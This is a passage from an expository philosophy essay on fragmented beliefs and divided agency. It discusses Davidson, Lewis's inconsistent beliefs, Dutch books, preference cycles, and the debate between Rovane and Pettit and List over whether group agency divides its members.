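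Davidson did not think that such divisions could go very far. He held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs and desires only if most of them fit together reasonably well. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he describes irrationality as a failure of reason in a creature that has reason, unlike the absence of reason in a stone. On this view, we can recognise the woman's contradiction only because we can make sense of most of what she thinks and does, so her irrationality is evidence of a largely rational person.

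The philosopher John Heil objected that Davidson's picture of the mind was implausible and that other models could explain irrationality without dividing the mind. Amen defends Davidson against both objections in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. Another difficulty is that if we draw a boundary wherever a mental cause fails to be a reason, the boundary only labels the failure. Davidson's structures are more informative if each explains several of a person's actions, as Lewis's fragments do.

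Davidson's structures contain desires, so they might rank options as Arrow's voters do. But the woman's wish for security changes what she believes, rather than being weighed against her evidence by a fixed rule. An aggregation rule would take that changed belief as given.

### Losses across situations

Each of Lewis's fragments may be consistent, but someone who knew about both could take advantage of him. Suppose a bookmaker offers him three tickets for 90 cents each. The first pays $1 if Nassau Street runs roughly east–west, the second pays $1 if the railway runs roughly north–south, and the third pays $1 if the two are roughly parallel. Lewis buys the first while on the street, the second while on the train and the third anywhere. He has spent $2.70, but at most two of the tickets can pay, so he is certain to lose at least 70 cents. In fact only the third pays, and he loses $1.70.

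Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anna is vulnerable to one only if she treats her beliefs as certainties. If she pays $1 for a $1 ticket on each of her 1,000 claims and another $1 for a ticket on the preface, she spends $1,001 and gets back at most $1,000. But if her prices match her probabilities, she pays 99.9 cents for each claim and about 63 cents for the preface, or about $999.63 in total. She then gains 37 cents if the book has at most one error, so she is not certain to lose money.

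The bookmaker's success does not show that Lewis was two agents. If one man bought the first and third tickets and another bought the second, the bookmaker could make the same profit, but we would say only that the two men disagreed. Lewis's bets seem irrational because one person pays for all of them.

They do show that keeping contradictory beliefs separate has a drawback. This drawback appears even without a bookmaker when a task requires all three beliefs at once. If a visitor had asked Lewis to draw a map of Princeton, he could not have drawn the street and the railway as he believed them to be. He would have had to change a belief or leave something out.

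### From beliefs to preferences

Preferences can be fragmented too. The woman might prefer job A to job B when she is with her parents, B to C with her colleagues, and C to A at weekends, like the holidaymaker whose identities each settled one comparison. As with Lewis, this alone does not make her several agents.

But when she has to choose among all three jobs, she is in the same position as Lewis when he has to draw the map. Whichever job she picks, she prefers one of the others. She can give up one of her preferences or, as Levi suggested, choose without resolving the conflict.

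Contradictory beliefs are usually easier to repair, because some fact makes at least one of them false. Lewis could have checked his beliefs with a compass at the station. The woman has no similar way to check whether A or C is better for her, unless one of her preferences depends on a mistaken belief about the jobs.

Conflicting wishes, however, threaten a person's unity less than contradictory beliefs do. The firm cannot be both expanding and not expanding, but job A can offer the woman more money while job C offers her more free time. She can reasonably still want both the money and the free time after choosing one job. Among preferences, the counterpart of a contradiction is a cycle in what she prefers overall at one time. When a preference changes, as her plan to wait for the larger reward does, the new preference does not contradict the old one.

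### How much division leaves one agent

If fragments share few beliefs, pursue different aims and never exchange information, at some point it becomes natural to speak of several agents in one body. Egan mentions imaginary cases in which one agent is present during the day and another at night, but he doubts that the boundary between one agent and several is easy to draw in general. Lewis's fragments overlapped and served the same desires, and he combined them once he noticed the conflict, so his case is far from the boundary.

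The philosopher Carol Rovane draws the line between one agent and another by what people are committed to. Rovane (2004), in *Rationality and persons*, holds that the one overarching demand of rationality on a person is to achieve overall rational unity. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, adds that this unity comes from effort and will, not nature, and that people can achieve it within a whole human life, within part of one, or across several lives in a group.

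On Rovane's view, forming a group agent tends to divide its members. Suppose the woman joins a research team whose members deliberate so closely that the team itself becomes an agent. Some of her thoughts at work then belong to the team's point of view. Her remaining thoughts may form a separate point of view, smaller than the one we would ordinarily call hers. She might conclude as part of the team that a project should continue, but conclude from her own smaller point of view that it should stop. Rovane would count these as the conclusions of two agents, so the woman would not have contradicted herself.

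Philip Pettit and Christian List agree that groups can be agents, but they do not think that a group's agency divides its members. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that their book aims to show that groups can be unified rational agents over and above their individual members. According to Rovane, they also hold that human beings are natural persons, who remain individual agents whatever groups they join.

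Pettit and List hold that a group must address any inconsistency it finds in its judgments. Since majority voting can produce contradictions even when every member is consistent, they propose constraints on how groups combine their members' views. A committee might vote provisionally on p, "if p then q" and q, check whether the results are consistent, and reopen one of the questions if they aren't. Its final view on that question may differ from the view of most of its members. A person who finds a contradiction in her own beliefs has a similar task, but on this view she is already one person before she starts.

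Rovane thinks that adjusting the votes does not address the source of the problem. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, so they may disagree on the next question. A group can reason as one agent only if its members respond to the same considerations. For one mind, this suggests that the woman should compare the reasons behind her three sources instead of counting them. If she got the impression that growth would not bring promotion because her interviewer mentioned a rule against promoting new staff, that rule may settle the matter no matter how many sources disagree.

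Committing to unity is also more realistic than requiring perfect consistency. Anna does not know which of her claims is false, so she cannot make her beliefs consistent by deleting it, but she can correct errors as readers report them. Egan notes that even when someone knows which beliefs conflict, some responses are better than others. It is good to keep the belief with stronger evidence and drop the other, but very bad to infer everything that follows from the contradiction.

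Rovane's test leaves open where the commitment is stored. If a man resolves at work to reconcile his beliefs but never remembers the resolution at home, his commitment may belong to only one fragment. The test also concerns persons who can reflect on their reasons. A starfish has no commitment to rational unity, but Ross can still count it as an agent because a consistent ranking explains its behaviour.

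The dispute matters most when someone permanently keeps two sets of beliefs and aims apart and has no intention of reconciling them. Rovane thinks such a human being may contain two agents, while Pettit and List see one person with a serious failure of rationality. Both sides could agree about everything she will do but would disagree about whether she breaks her own promise when she refuses in the evening to do what she promised in the morning.
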